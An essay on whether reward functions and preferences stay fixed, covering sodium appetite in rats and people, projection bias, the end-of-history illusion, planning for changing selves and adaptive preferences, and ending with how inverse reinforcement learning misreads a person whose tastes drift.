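The physiologist Michel Cabanac argued in 1971 that pleasure depends on whether something helps the body at that moment. He used the word alliesthesia for the way a person's internal state can make the same stimulus pleasant or unpleasant. Cool water on the hand, for example, feels pleasant to someone who is overheated and unpleasant to someone who is chilled.

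Distance from a set point deep in the body can't explain every such case. *Effect of time-of-day on human dynamic thermal perception* reports that warming or cooling part of the skin can be pleasant even when core temperature hasn't changed, and that people also felt pleasure when a local discomfort suddenly stopped. A modeller could reasonably add skin temperature and its rate of change to the list of variables, since the skin senses both, but each addition makes it easier for the formula to fit whatever people report.

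Sodium provides a stricter test, because researchers can create a need that an animal has never had before. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) did this with rats. Whenever a particular metal lever slid into the cage, they squirted water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rats' mouths, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and gnawed it, though they had only ever found the salt water disgusting.

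The rats had no chance to learn that the salt would now be good for them. If their brains had stored a single bad value for the lever, they would have avoided it until they tasted the salt again. Keramati and Gutkin's formula can turn a negative reward positive, unlike some simpler models that only multiply the reward by a positive number representing need. Suppose sodium has a set point of 10 and the squirt adds 4. If the rat's sodium is at 10, the squirt raises drive from 0 to 16, so the reward is −16. If its sodium is at 5, the squirt lowers drive from 25 to 1, so the reward is 24. A rat that remembers what the lever brings can work out the lever's new value from the state of its body.

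At least for salt, some aspect of reward seems to be in place before experience. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, sodium need makes rats both like and want salt more, even if they found it disgusting before.

This is harder to locate in one part of the brain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine cells in rodents respond differently to the taste of salt when the body is short of sodium, as a need-based reward signal should. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to motivation, did not change the animals' appetite for salt. Several circuits may contribute, so "the reward function" may describe their combined effect rather than any one of them.

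### Salt need and salt preference

Gary Beauchamp and colleagues (1990) depleted volunteers of sodium with a very low-sodium diet and diuretics, which make the kidneys excrete more sodium. The volunteers then found salty food more appealing. Yet in the diet trials described earlier, people who ate less salt for months came to prefer less salty food.

Both results can be right, because the people in the diet trials were probably not short of sodium. In *Salt need needs investigation*, Leshem (2020) puts the body's sodium requirement at about 500 mg a day. The students at the clinical research centre still got about three times that from their low-sodium meals. The Institute of Medicine distinguishes salt need, which arises when the body lacks sodium, from salt preference, the liking for salt among people who already have enough. A sodium shortage makes salt more appealing, while people who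 get enough sodium come to prefer less salt after months of mildly salted food.

A single formula can include both effects. If $c$ is the saltiness of a dish and $p$ the diner's preferred level, her reward could be

$$r = [D(h) - D(h + k)] - (c - p)^2$$

where $h$ is the sodium in her body and $k$ is what the dish adds, after the kidneys have removed any surplus. When she has enough sodium, $k$ is close to zero and only the second part matters. If she lost a lot of sodium through illness after a year of mild food, the first part should make salty broth attractive again, although $p$ was still low. Nobody seems to have tested this. Her body's need for sodium may well have a biological set point, but $p$ depends on what she has been eating.

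The evidence that people crave salt when they need it is also weaker than the evidence for rats. Mattes (1997), in *The taste for salt in humans*, accepts that people have this appetite only when sodium depletion is severe and prolonged. Leshem argues that no reliable study shows that people who lack sodium spontaneously want salt, and that people can die of a shortage with salt within reach. *The Sodium Priority Hypothesis*, a more recent review, lists randomised depletion studies in humans among the research still needed. People may have lost much of a response that rats still have, or the 1990 volunteers may have shown a real but modest version of it.

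### Reward that depends on what a person expects

A reward can also lose its effect without satisfying a bodily need, as when someone gets used to a pay rise. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* points out that reinforcement theory and habituation theory conflict here. Repeating a reward should strengthen the behaviour that produces it, but should also make the reward less effective. Both can happen in the same animal if the reward depends on what the animal has come to expect.

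Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why evolution might have produced creatures that get used to good things and compare what they have with what they want. They simulated agents that had to find food on a grid of 49 squares. The designer wanted an agent to spend as much time as possible at the food, which counted 1 per step, while most other squares counted 0. But the agent could learn from a different reward:

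$$f = w_1 r + w_2(r - Q) + w_3(r - \rho)$$

where $r$ is the designer's score, $Q$ is what the agent has come to expect from that action, $\rho$ is an aspiration level and the $w$s are fixed weights. The table gives the average total of the designer's score for the best agent of each kind.

| What the agent's reward depends on | Food stays in one place (2,500 steps) | Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) |
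|---|---|---|
| Designer's score only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Score compared with expectation | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Score compared with aspiration | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Both comparisons | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped mainly because it made agents explore. With an aspiration of 0.9, an empty square scores −0.9, so the agent leaves and tries somewhere new. An agent that sees only the designer's score gets 0 from every empty square and wanders at random until it finds the food. When the food moves, an agent that expected to find it gets a negative score at once and starts searching sooner.

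The aspiration had to suit the environment. If it was too high, every square looked bad and the agent learned a poor route. At −0.1, empty squares were mildly satisfying, so the agent would probably never find the food. Dubey and colleagues treat the agent's own reward as a rough stand-in for its happiness, which they admit is simplistic, and suggest that the most successful agents were moderately unhappy at times.

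A simulation like this can show that a kind of reward would be useful, but not that people have it. The researchers searched for the weights and aspirations that worked best in each environment, so the agents did not have to learn their own aspirations. The agents also explored crudely, so another incentive to try new squares, such as a novelty bonus, might have helped as much. A person getting used to a pay rise is also in a different position from a program looking for food on a grid.

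Still, the simulation shows that reward can depend on learning even when its formula is fixed. The weights never change during an agent's life, but the reward for the same food falls as the agent learns to expect it. Anyone who defends a fixed function of this kind has to include the agent's expectations in the state, much as Stigler and Becker included a listener's musical skill.

Expectation could explain part of what happened in the salt trials. Mild soup disappoints a diner who expects salty soup, but the disappointment fades as she learns to expect less salt. If more salt is always better, salty soup should then be a pleasant surprise. But in the year-long trial described in *Effect of dietary sodium restriction on taste responses to sodium chloride*, people came to rate very salty soup lower. Expectation can explain this only if it sets the level of salt that tastes best, so that both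 saltier and milder food taste worse.

### Fixed for how long?

A reward function might stay the same for a day, for a lifetime or across a species. Evidence for one of these claims may have little bearing on the others.

The case for a fixed reward function is strongest over a single day. Hunger, thirst and cold change what people want within hours, and a rule with fixed set points can account for many of these changes. But set points can move during an illness. Someone with a fever of 38°C may shiver and ask for blankets because her body is regulating its temperature around a higher set point than usual, whereas a function with a set point of 37°C would predict that she wants to cool down. A modeller could keep the function fixed by including infection in the state, since doctors can check for an infection without asking whether she wants a blanket.

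The assumption that set points are fixed is much less secure over a lifetime. Keramati and Gutkin make this assumption, but suggest that letting experience move set points could help explain drug tolerance, addiction and obesity. Some researchers doubt that body weight has a set point at all. They think weight settles where opposing influences balance, as the level of a lake depends on how much water flows in and out. Keramati and Gutkin reply that such a model can be rewritten with a set point at the level where it settles. That may be correct mathematically, but if a year of eating cheap, high-calorie food raises that level, the "set point" depends on the food available as well as on biology.

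*How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences* simulates agents that may habituate under stress, replacing their original goals with new ones. Each agent's tendency to habituate is fixed, so there could be a fixed function that determines how goals change, even if the goals themselves aren't fixed. The model assumes that goals can change, so it doesn't show that stress changes people's goals in this way.

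A reward function fixed for life can't easily account for changes that come with growth, unless age or some measure of maturity is part of the state. Some apparent changes in reward may be changes in perception. The Institute of Medicine suggests that babies begin to like salt partly because the cells that detect it mature. If so, salt could have been rewarding all along to anyone able to taste it properly. The tests with sugar water suggest that this explanation works less well for adolescents' declining taste for sugar.

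Events in early life may change the reward function itself. Leshem describes a study of 41 children in which those who had lost more sodium soon after birth tended to eat a higher-sodium diet about ten years later. Other studies link a mother's severe morning sickness, which may deprive the fetus of sodium, to a stronger liking for salt in her children. This human evidence is only correlational, and families differ in many other ways, but the Institute of Medicine reports that early sodium depletion in rodent experiments permanently changed the brain circuits that control salt intake. Sodium loss in adults seems to have no comparable lasting effect on how much people like salt. The function may therefore be easier to change in infancy than later.

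Leshem considers early salt loss a better-supported cause of later salt appetite than early exposure to salty food. This makes the earlier finding about babies who had eaten bread and cereal less certain, although both causes could operate.

Brain changes in adults are harder to interpret. In the yoghurt trial, the rich snack strengthened brain responses both to a milkshake and during a learning task unrelated to food. The stronger response to the milkshake might reflect a learned value or a change in primary reward. The stronger response during the learning task might mean that people learned differently, which would be a change in $\alpha$, not $r$, in the formula for $Q$. Changes in brain tissue are also ambiguous. The review *Signal Transduction of Mineralocorticoid and Angiotensin II Receptors* reports that sodium depletion alters the branches of nerve cells in rats' nucleus accumbens.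 That could be how a fixed rule responds to a new need, or a change in the rule.

Researchers could look for clearer evidence that diet changes primary reward by giving people a food they had never tasted, with hunger and sodium levels kept the same. Each person would be randomly assigned to taste it either before or after months on a changed diet, so that nobody learned from a first tasting. A difference in enjoyment between the two groups would be hard to attribute to need or to learning about that food. People might still generalise from similar foods, so the new food would have to be quite unlike anything in the diet.

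A reward function fixed for a species would be one that evolution has given all its members. Dubey and colleagues compare evolution to the designer who picks an agent's reward, and Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points and the shape of the drive function as tuned by evolution. Some limits do belong to a whole species. Cats can't detect sweet compounds, so exposure will never teach a cat to like the sweetness of sugar. But people differ in how much sweetness and salt they prefer, so a function shared by all humans would need to include the facts about age, genes and early life that make their tastes differ.

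Keramati and Gutkin also limit their theory to rewards that the body regulates, and say that extending it to social rewards and novelty remains a key challenge. Nobody has found a bodily variable that returns to its set point when someone hears Mozart, so their formula can't yet explain why someone who found him boring at 20 enjoys him at 40.

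## Do people foresee changes in their preferences, and how should they plan for them?

A 20-year-old who finds Mozart boring may be glad at 40 that she kept up the piano. Whether practising is worth the trouble depends partly on what she will enjoy in 20 years, so she has to predict her own tastes. People often foresee which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much. Even if she predicted hers perfectly, she would have to decide whether to act on the tastes she has at 20 or the ones she will have at 40.

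### Projection bias

Loewenstein and colleagues use the name projection bias for people's tendency to exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. If a person is now in state $s'$ and will later be in state $s$, she predicts that consuming $c$ will give her

$$\tilde{u}(c, s \mid s') = (1 - \alpha)\,u(c, s) + \alpha\,u(c, s')$$

where $u(c, s)$ is the utility she will really get, $u(c, s')$ is what she would get in her present state, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. If $\alpha$ is 0 she predicts correctly, and if it is 1 she expects her tastes never to change.

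Take the salt diner from the earlier worked example. A year of mild food would bring her health benefits worth 2.6, against losses of 0.42 as she adapts, or 7.9 if her tastes stayed as they are. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, she predicts a loss of

$$0.5 \times 0.42 + 0.5 \times 7.9 \approx 4.2$$

This is more than 2.6, so she stays with salty food, although switching would have left her about 2.2 better off. She knows she will adapt, but not how completely. She would switch only if $\alpha$ were below about 0.29.

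The experiment in which office workers chose a snack a week ahead gives a rough idea of how strong the bias is. Some workers would have the same appetite on both days. Others were hungry when they chose but would have just eaten when they got the snack, or the reverse. The table gives the share who picked crisps, nuts or chocolate over fruit, as Loewenstein and colleagues report it.

| | Will be hungry when the snack arrives | Will have just eaten when it arrives |
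|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Just eaten when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Hungry people who chose a snack to eat after lunch allowed for some of the change in their appetite. If they had allowed for all of it, 26 per cent would have picked an unhealthy snack, the same share as among people who had just eaten both when they chose and at the time they were choosing for. In fact 42 per cent did, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.3. The same calculation for people who had just eaten and chose for an afternoon when they would be hungry gives about 0.4. These estimates are rough because they use shares of people in place of utilities, but either value would be enough to keep the diner on salty food.

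When the snacks arrived, the researchers let everyone choose again. Of those who had planned to eat fruit, 82 per cent took something else if they were hungry at the time, and 62 to 69 per cent did so if they had just eaten. Hardly anyone switched to fruit. Projection bias can't explain this in people whose appetite was the same on both days, because their appetite when they first chose was a good guide to their later one. Read and van Leeuwen think these people knew what they would want and were trying to make their future selves behave better, like a smoker who promises to quit after one last cigarette. The choices in the table may therefore reflect good intentions as well as predicted appetite.

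Other evidence that Loewenstein and colleagues collect fits the model quite well. On average, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted \$6.37 to sell it, while people without one would pay only \$1.85. Owners guessed that buyers would pay \$3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask \$4.39, even though they were paid for accurate guesses. Both guesses correspond to an $\alpha$ of about 0.45. These people were predicting other people's prices, but in a separate study people also underestimated how much they themselves would ask for a mug once they owned it.

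Patients misjudge how far they will adapt to illness. People waiting for a kidney transplant predicted what their quality of life would be a year later with or without one. Those who received a kidney overestimated the quality of life they later reported, and those who did not underestimated it. In a related study, people who were not patients predicted quality of life with a serious condition. Their predictions came closer to patients' own reports after researchers got them to think more carefully about adaptation.

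People can misjudge how repeated exposure will change their preferences. They expect to get used to noise, but often find it more irritating over time. Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell (1992) had people eat the same food and listen to the same piece of music day after day. According to Read and van Leeuwen, participants greatly overestimated how tired of these things they would become. Kahneman and Snell also found little or no relation between the changes individuals predicted and the changes they went through. Such repetition can raise liking as well as lower it, so people may be worse at foreseeing the effects of exposure than those of hunger.

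Projection bias can also upset plans for a whole lifetime. In Loewenstein and colleagues' model of spending, a person gets used to a higher standard of living faster than she expects. She spends too much when she is young, and later saves less than she intended because she has come to need more. The bias also makes people buy too many durable goods, because they can't easily undo a purchase but can make one later if they first decide against it. Someone looking at a tent on the first warm day of spring may buy it because she expects to stay as keen on camping all year. If she first sees it on a wet day and decides not to buy it, she can still change her mind when the weather improves.

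### Did the gym-goers foresee a habit?

Acland and Levy (2015), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, seemed to show projection bias about habits. Students predicted their future gym visits before and after a month in which some earned money for going. Predictions fell in both groups, but the paid students' fell by about 0.4 visits a week less. Acland and Levy took this to mean that the paid students had formed a habit they had not foreseen.

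This conclusion depended on a mistake. *Comment on "Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance"* (März, 2019) showed that Acland and Levy had misreported some of their estimates, and that the correct ones do not confirm any habit. März points out that the students were therefore right not to predict one. The small lasting increase in visits described earlier no longer has good support, and the experiment can't show whether people foresee habits.

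Before the paid month, the students predicted 2.5 to 5.5 times as many gym visits as they later made. Acland and Levy attribute this to overconfidence about self-control, though the students may also have expected more free time. Either way, the overestimate doesn't show that they misjudged how much they would enjoy exercise.

### The end-of-history illusion

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked whether people underestimate how much they will change over ten years. They surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. In the study of preferences, 7,130 people named their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and their best friend. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to say either whether each answer had been different ten years earlier or whether it would be different ten years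 later.

One study compared the predictions of 30-year-olds, for example, with the memories of 40-year-olds, because both concern the years between 30 and 40. People predicted less change in their preferences than those ten years older remembered. The effect was modest, with a coefficient of 0.19, and it was weaker among older people but still present in the over-50s. In a smaller study of 170 people, one group said they would pay \$129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Another group would pay only \$80 on average to see their favourite band from ten years ago play the following week.

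The researchers compared predictions with memories, and Jarrett (2013) points out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the people looking back may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to deal with this in the preference study by asking for simple facts, such as the name of a best friend. They also looked at a survey that tested the same American adults' personalities twice, about nine years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the survey gave 0.52. Their own participants' memories gave almost the same figure, 0.51, while the predictions gave 0.65. But the survey used a different questionnaire, and two tests taken years apart would disagree a little even if nobody had changed.

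A subtler objection is that "no change" may be the best prediction even for someone who is sure she will change. Suppose a woman expects to become one point more or one point less outgoing, and has no idea which. Her best single guess is her current score. The questions about favourite things have a similar flaw. If each of her five answers has a 40 per cent chance of changing, "the same" is the best guess for each. She will predict no changes, although on average two of the five will change.

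Quoidbach and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking another 1,163 people only how much they had changed, or would change, as a person. People again predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The concert prices are harder to defend because, as Jarrett notes, fans of a former favourite band know about its disappointing later albums and may have already seen it several times, while fans of a current favourite can hope that its best work is still to come.

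Following the same people over time would settle the question of memory. In *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) used data from 2,390 Americans who rated their lives from 0 to 10, predicted their rating in ten years' time, and rated their lives again about nine years later. They concluded that most people predicted the right amount of change or too much. But 38 per cent predicted the right amount, 26 per cent too much and 36 per cent too little, so it is equally true that most predicted the right amount or too little.

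Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed the same survey and found that people's scores changed by about 0.15 points more than they had predicted. The average score stayed level only because some people's rises offset other people's falls. A difference this small could partly be random variation, since a person may call her life a 7 in one interview and an 8 in another when nothing has changed. This variation affects the predicted change less, because people gave their present score and their prediction in the same interview. Life satisfaction is also not a preference, since someone can become happier and still want what she wanted before.

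### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

Loewenstein and colleagues mention a stressed student who starts smoking and plans to quit when she graduates, but is addicted by then and continues. Robert Strotz (1955) asked what people should do if they know they will later want to abandon a plan. Peter Hammond (1976) applied the question to changing tastes, using a potential addict as his example. The student's choices form a small tree. Each ending has two invented scores, the first based on her tastes before she starts smoking and the second on her tastes at graduation if she has been smoking.

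```
First year
 |-- Don't start:  never smokes                  (5, 3)
 |-- Start
      Graduation
       |-- Quit:      smokes only as a student   (6, 4)
       |-- Carry on:  smokes for life            (0, 8)
```

A naive planner goes by her present scores and assumes she will stick to the plan. She starts because the best ending has a score of 6. At graduation, she scores carrying on at 8 and quitting at 4, so she carries on and ends up with the life she originally scored at 0.

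A sophisticated planner begins at the end of the decision tree and works backwards. She sees that once she has started she will carry on, so she compares never smoking, at 5, with smoking for life, at 0, and doesn't start. She might also find a way to restrict her later choices, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors bind him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Suppose she gives a friend £1,000, to be returned only if she quits at graduation. If losing the money would lower her score by more than 4 points, judged by her tastes at that time, she will quit, so she can safely start.

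Projection bias can make this kind of planning fail. At graduation she will prefer carrying on to quitting by 4 points, but now she prefers quitting by 6. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, she predicts that she will prefer quitting by 1 point. She works backwards through the tree, concludes that it is safe to start, and ends up smoking for life. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, she would predict a preference of 1 point for carrying on and would not start.

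A resolute planner starts smoking and then quits because that was her plan. Edward McClennen, who developed the idea of resolute planning in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), argued that it can serve a person better than sophisticated planning. In this example, the first-year student scores starting and then quitting at 6 and never starting at 5, and the graduate scores them at 4 and 3. The sophisticated planner never starts, so she gets the result she likes less at both times.

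The resolute planner has to quit when she would rather carry on. McClennen needs the plan itself to give her a reason to quit, even though she no longer has the tastes it was based on. Plans do seem to have some influence on what people do. Among Read and van Leeuwen's participants who had just eaten when the snack arrived, about 30 per cent of those who had also made their earlier choice after lunch ended up with fruit, compared with about 18 per cent of those who had chosen while hungry and had planned to eat less fruit. Their appetites were now the same, so the earlier choice may have made the difference. However, there were only 50 people in each group, and the researchers had not set out to test this.

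Sticking to a plan is easier to justify against impatience, which was Strotz's main concern, than against a change of taste. In an example from Read and van Leeuwen, a healthy snack is worth 25 when someone eats it and 200 later, and an unhealthy one is worth 100 at both times. The person halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. If she chooses just before eating, the healthy snack scores 125 and the unhealthy one 150, so she takes the unhealthy one. If she chooses in advance, all the values are in the future and are halved, so the scores are 112.5 and 100 and she plans to eat the healthy one. Her liking for the two snacks never changes, so she gets more of what she wants overall by sticking to her plan.

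The salt diner, by contrast, would gain nothing by keeping to a plan to go back to salty food after a year if by then she preferred mild soup. She would have done better to try mild food for a month before deciding anything. After four weeks, her loss in the coming week would be 0.026 and the health benefit would be 0.05, so she wouldn't need an accurate prediction to see that mild food was worth continuing.

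### Whose preferences should count?

Suppose a woman of 30 has to choose between staying in a noisy city and moving permanently to a quiet village. She now scores city life at 8 and village life at 3. She correctly predicts that she will score city life at 6 if she stays, because the city will gradually lose some of its charm, and village life at 7 if she moves, because she will get used to the quiet over a few months.

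On one view, only her present preferences matter, so she should stay. Her future preferences can move her to act only if she cares about them now, and that concern is then one of her present preferences. This view also allows people to protect the ideals they want to keep. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian with socialist ideals who will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. He doesn't regard his middle-aged preferences as a better guide than his present ones, and it is hard to say that he must.

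But Parfit also considers a man who most wanted to be a poet when he was young and now has no wish to write. It would be odd to tell him that he still has a strong reason to write poems. If a preference stops giving someone a reason to act once they no longer hold it, the 30-year-old's dislike of villages will soon stop giving her a reason to avoid them, yet it would have determined where she lives for the next 50 years.

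Another view is that each period of a life should be judged by the preferences held during it. R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that we should count what a person wants now for now and what she will want later for later, but not what she now wants for later. Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) discusses someone who would rather be single if she married and would rather be married if she stayed single. Bykvist judges each life only by the preferences she would have about it while living it, however attractive the other life would look from there. On this view the woman should move, since 7 is more than 6, unless the first few months would be very bad.

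Theories that count future preferences have trouble with preferences that someone creates to satisfy them. Parfit imagines an offer of an addictive drug that produces no pleasure. Every morning the addict wakes with a very strong desire for another injection, and a free supply lets her satisfy it at once. If a life goes better the more desires a person satisfies, the drug improves her life, but few people would accept the offer. Parfit suggested looking at what someone prefers about her life as a whole. Bykvist can give a similar answer, because an addict may satisfy her desire every morning and still not favour the life she is leading. This answer helps less if the drug also makes her content with her life.

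A compromise is to give all of a person's selves some weight. Richard Pettigrew proposes this in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). In a simplified form, the value of option $x$ is

$$V(x) = w_1 u_{\text{past}}(x) + w_2 u_{\text{present}}(x) + w_3 u_{\text{future}}(x)$$

where the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ add up to 1. If the woman ignores her past, staying is worth $8w_2 + 6w_3$ and moving is worth $3w_2 + 7w_3$. She should move only if her present self has less than a sixth of the weight. That could be reasonable if she will spend most of her life in the village. Her past self may deserve some weight as well, for instance if she worked two jobs at 20 to be able to live in the city. The young Russian's ideals would likewise count for something with the middle-aged landowner, without settling the matter.

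Someone has to set the weights. If the present self does, she can give herself nearly all the weight, which brings back the view that only present preferences matter. The numbers also have to be on a common scale. The village dweller's 7 has to be more than the city dweller's 6, and her choices can't show that it is, for the same reason that the diner's food choices couldn't show whether she was better off after adapting.

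The remaining option is a standard that does not depend on preferences. Objective-list theories hold that things such as health, knowledge and close friendships are good for a person whether or not she wants them. The woman could then ask where she would be healthier and have better friends, and her answer wouldn't have to change with her tastes. Such a theory also easily explains what is wrong with the drug. But it may recommend a life that doesn't appeal to the person who would live it. Peter Railton (1986) argued that something can't be good for a person if she would find nothing appealing in it even when fully rational and informed. People also disagree about what belongs on the list, and whoever writes it gains some authority over other people's lives.

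### Experiences that can't be judged beforehand

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that for some choices, a person can't know what her future preferences will be. Her examples include becoming a vampire and having a first child. A person learns something from such an experience that she could not have learned otherwise, and it may also change what she cares about most. A prospective mother does not know $u(c, s)$ in the projection-bias formula, so she could not predict correctly even with no projection bias ($\alpha = 0$).

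A natural reply is to ask people who have already made the choice. If 60 per cent of similar women who moved to the village scored their lives at 7 and the rest at 3, the woman could expect a score of 5.4 and decide to stay in the city. Pettigrew defends an approach like this, in which a person assigns probabilities to the utility functions she might end up with. She needs to know only how likely she is to value village life to a given degree, not how it will feel.

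Paul worries that someone who chooses this way lets statistics replace her own view of what her life should be like. She suggests that people can choose partly on whether they want to discover who they would become. That seems reasonable when deciding whether to have a child, but it helps less when both options would change a person. If nearly all parents say they are glad to have had children, that may be because parenthood suits people, or because it turns them into people who are glad to be parents. The woman can use their testimony to help predict her future preferences, but not to decide how much weight to give them.

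### Does it matter how a preference came about?

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive if a person has unintentionally adjusted what she wants to what she can get, like the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. If adaptive preferences count as much as any others, a government could satisfy people by reducing their options until they stopped wanting more. As a real example, Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it.

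The woman in the opening example also stopped liking sweet coffee after she lost an option, when the office kitchen ran out of sugar. Elster suggested that if a preference is only an adjustment to a lack of options, it should tend to reverse when the options return. Hers didn't, as she found her colleague's sweet coffee unpleasant. She seems to have acquired a taste, whereas the fox would presumably enjoy the grapes if he could get them. But this doesn't show that her new preference is wiser, since a taste can last after an option returns just because it had a long time to form.

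The best reason to discount preferences that come from habituation is that they would have formed around almost anything. We normally treat a person's preference as some evidence of what is good for her, because we assume it responds to the qualities of the thing she prefers. But a diner who prefers low-salt soup because she ate it for months might have come to prefer saltier soup if she had eaten that instead, so her preference is weak evidence of which soup is better for her. A company that controlled what she ate could also create the preferences it later used to defend its food.

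The best argument on the other side is that her old preference also came from habit. She liked salty soup because she had grown up with salty food. If her new taste doesn't count because it came from habit, her old one doesn't count either and gives her no reason to go back. Many of the values someone might use to criticise her tastes also came from upbringing and repetition. She also enjoys her mild soup, wherever the taste for it came from.

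This second argument seems to me to go too far only if it leads us to accept every adapted preference, and the malnourished women show why we shouldn't. Like the diner, they got used to what they had, but their poor food and dirty water were harming them, while her mild soup is harmless. To distinguish the two cases, we need to look at what each preference leads to or apply a standard such as health. Someone who thinks origins matter could instead ask whether a preference would survive if the person learned how she came to have it and what else was possible. The diner would probably still enjoy her soup. Nussbaum reports that the women became much more dissatisfied after a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation.

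## What goes wrong when a single reward function is inferred from changing behaviour?

Engineers often use inverse reinforcement learning to build software that acts on what a person wants. The method infers a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour. Most versions fit one function to the whole record of behaviour, so they can go badly wrong if the person's tastes changed while the software was collecting it. For example, a diner who has got used to low-salt soup can tell that her taste has changed, but an app that plans her meals has only a record of how much salt she added in the past.

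### From choices to a reward function

The observer knows every part of a Markov decision process except the reward function, and has a record of what the person did. He then assumes that she roughly maximises her reward. If he assumed that she did so perfectly, a single slip would rule out the right answer. A common version of the assumption is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

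where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that she takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ now stands for the value of that action, counting the rewards that follow from it. If black coffee has a value of 2 and sweet coffee a value of 1, she picks black about 73 per cent of the time.

Finally, the observer searches for the reward function $R$ that makes the recorded choices most likely:

$$\max_R \; \prod_t \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t)$$

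This last step assumes that the reward function is constant. The same $R$ appears in every term of the product, so a choice from last January counts as much as one from yesterday. In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) call this assumption a severe limitation for research on animals, whose rewards may vary with thirst, tiredness and curiosity. But it lets the observer pool hundreds of choices, each of which reveals little by itself.

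Even a fixed reward function is hard to infer from behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of someone who moves from A to B, who may like B or dislike A. A single function can explain changing choices if the state includes whatever changed, such as a diner's preferred level of salt, but the inference goes wrong when the observer leaves that out.

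### One number for a diner who changes

Suppose the salt diner is eating mild food, and her preferred level falls from 0.72 per cent towards 0.33, closing 20 per cent of the gap each week as before. Once a week she salts a test portion of soup to taste, and the app records the result. After 24 readings, the app fits the reward $-(c - p)^2$ with a single value of $p$. The best fit is the average of the readings:

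$$\hat{p} = 0.33 + \frac{0.39}{24}\sum_{t=0}^{23} 0.8^t \approx 0.41$$

Her preferred level passed through 0.41 around the eighth reading and kept falling, so this number doesn't match what she preferred at either the start or the end of the record.

The app will therefore predict her next choice wrongly. By the last reading she likes 0.33, so soup at 0.41 has about a quarter more salt than she wants. More readings reduce the error only slowly. After a full year of weekly readings, the average is still about 0.37 because it includes the higher readings from the first few weeks.

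The app will also mistake drift in her taste for noise. Let the chance that she stops at salt level $c$ be proportional to $e^{-\beta(c-p)^2}$, where $p$ is the level she likes and $\beta$ measures how precisely she aims for it. If her readings in any one week would typically vary by about 0.02, $\beta$ is 1,250. But the 24 readings vary by about 0.11 around a fixed 0.41, so the app estimates a $\beta$ of only 44. It would treat her as hardly caring how salty her soup is, and might give her taste too little weight against price or convenience.

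An observer could catch this second error by looking at the order of the readings. Leaving aside the small weekly variation, the first eight are all above 0.41 and the other 16 are all below it. If the order were random, the eight high readings would all come first only about once in 735,000 times.

The third error is to mistake habit for preference, and the order of the readings may not reveal it. Suppose she now likes 0.33, but half of her salting still follows an old routine that used to bring soup to 0.72. She will add salt until it reaches about 0.53. If the routine persists, the readings will settle there, and the app will report a steady preference for soup that she finds too salty. It would make a similar mistake about the overtrained rats that kept pressing a lever for pellets they no longer wanted.

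### Asking people the same question again

Several studies have looked for this kind of instability by giving people the same moral choices on different days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and past drinking. Each session had 60 comparisons, counting repeats, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

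Participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier study with fewer people and ten sessions in two weeks, found that 10 to 18 per cent of answers to controversial cases changed. These figures alone don't show that anyone's preferences changed, since a person who finds two patients equally deserving may answer differently each time. Keswani and colleagues' main measure also combines changes within a session with changes between sessions, although a reversal within half an hour is much more likely to be noise than one after a week.

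To look for changes in how people decided, the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared what that person's models predicted for the same new cases. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was only −0.12. The researchers called people "model unstable" if the agreement between their models was below the median. That definition puts half of the people (202 of 404) in the unstable group however much they changed, so we can't tell from the study what share of people really changed.

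*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) also found that the weights many participants gave to patients' features varied considerably between sessions, and described this as a change in their underlying utility functions. Some of the variation could be estimation error, because fitting several weights to a limited number of answers gives slightly different results each time, even for a person who hasn't changed.

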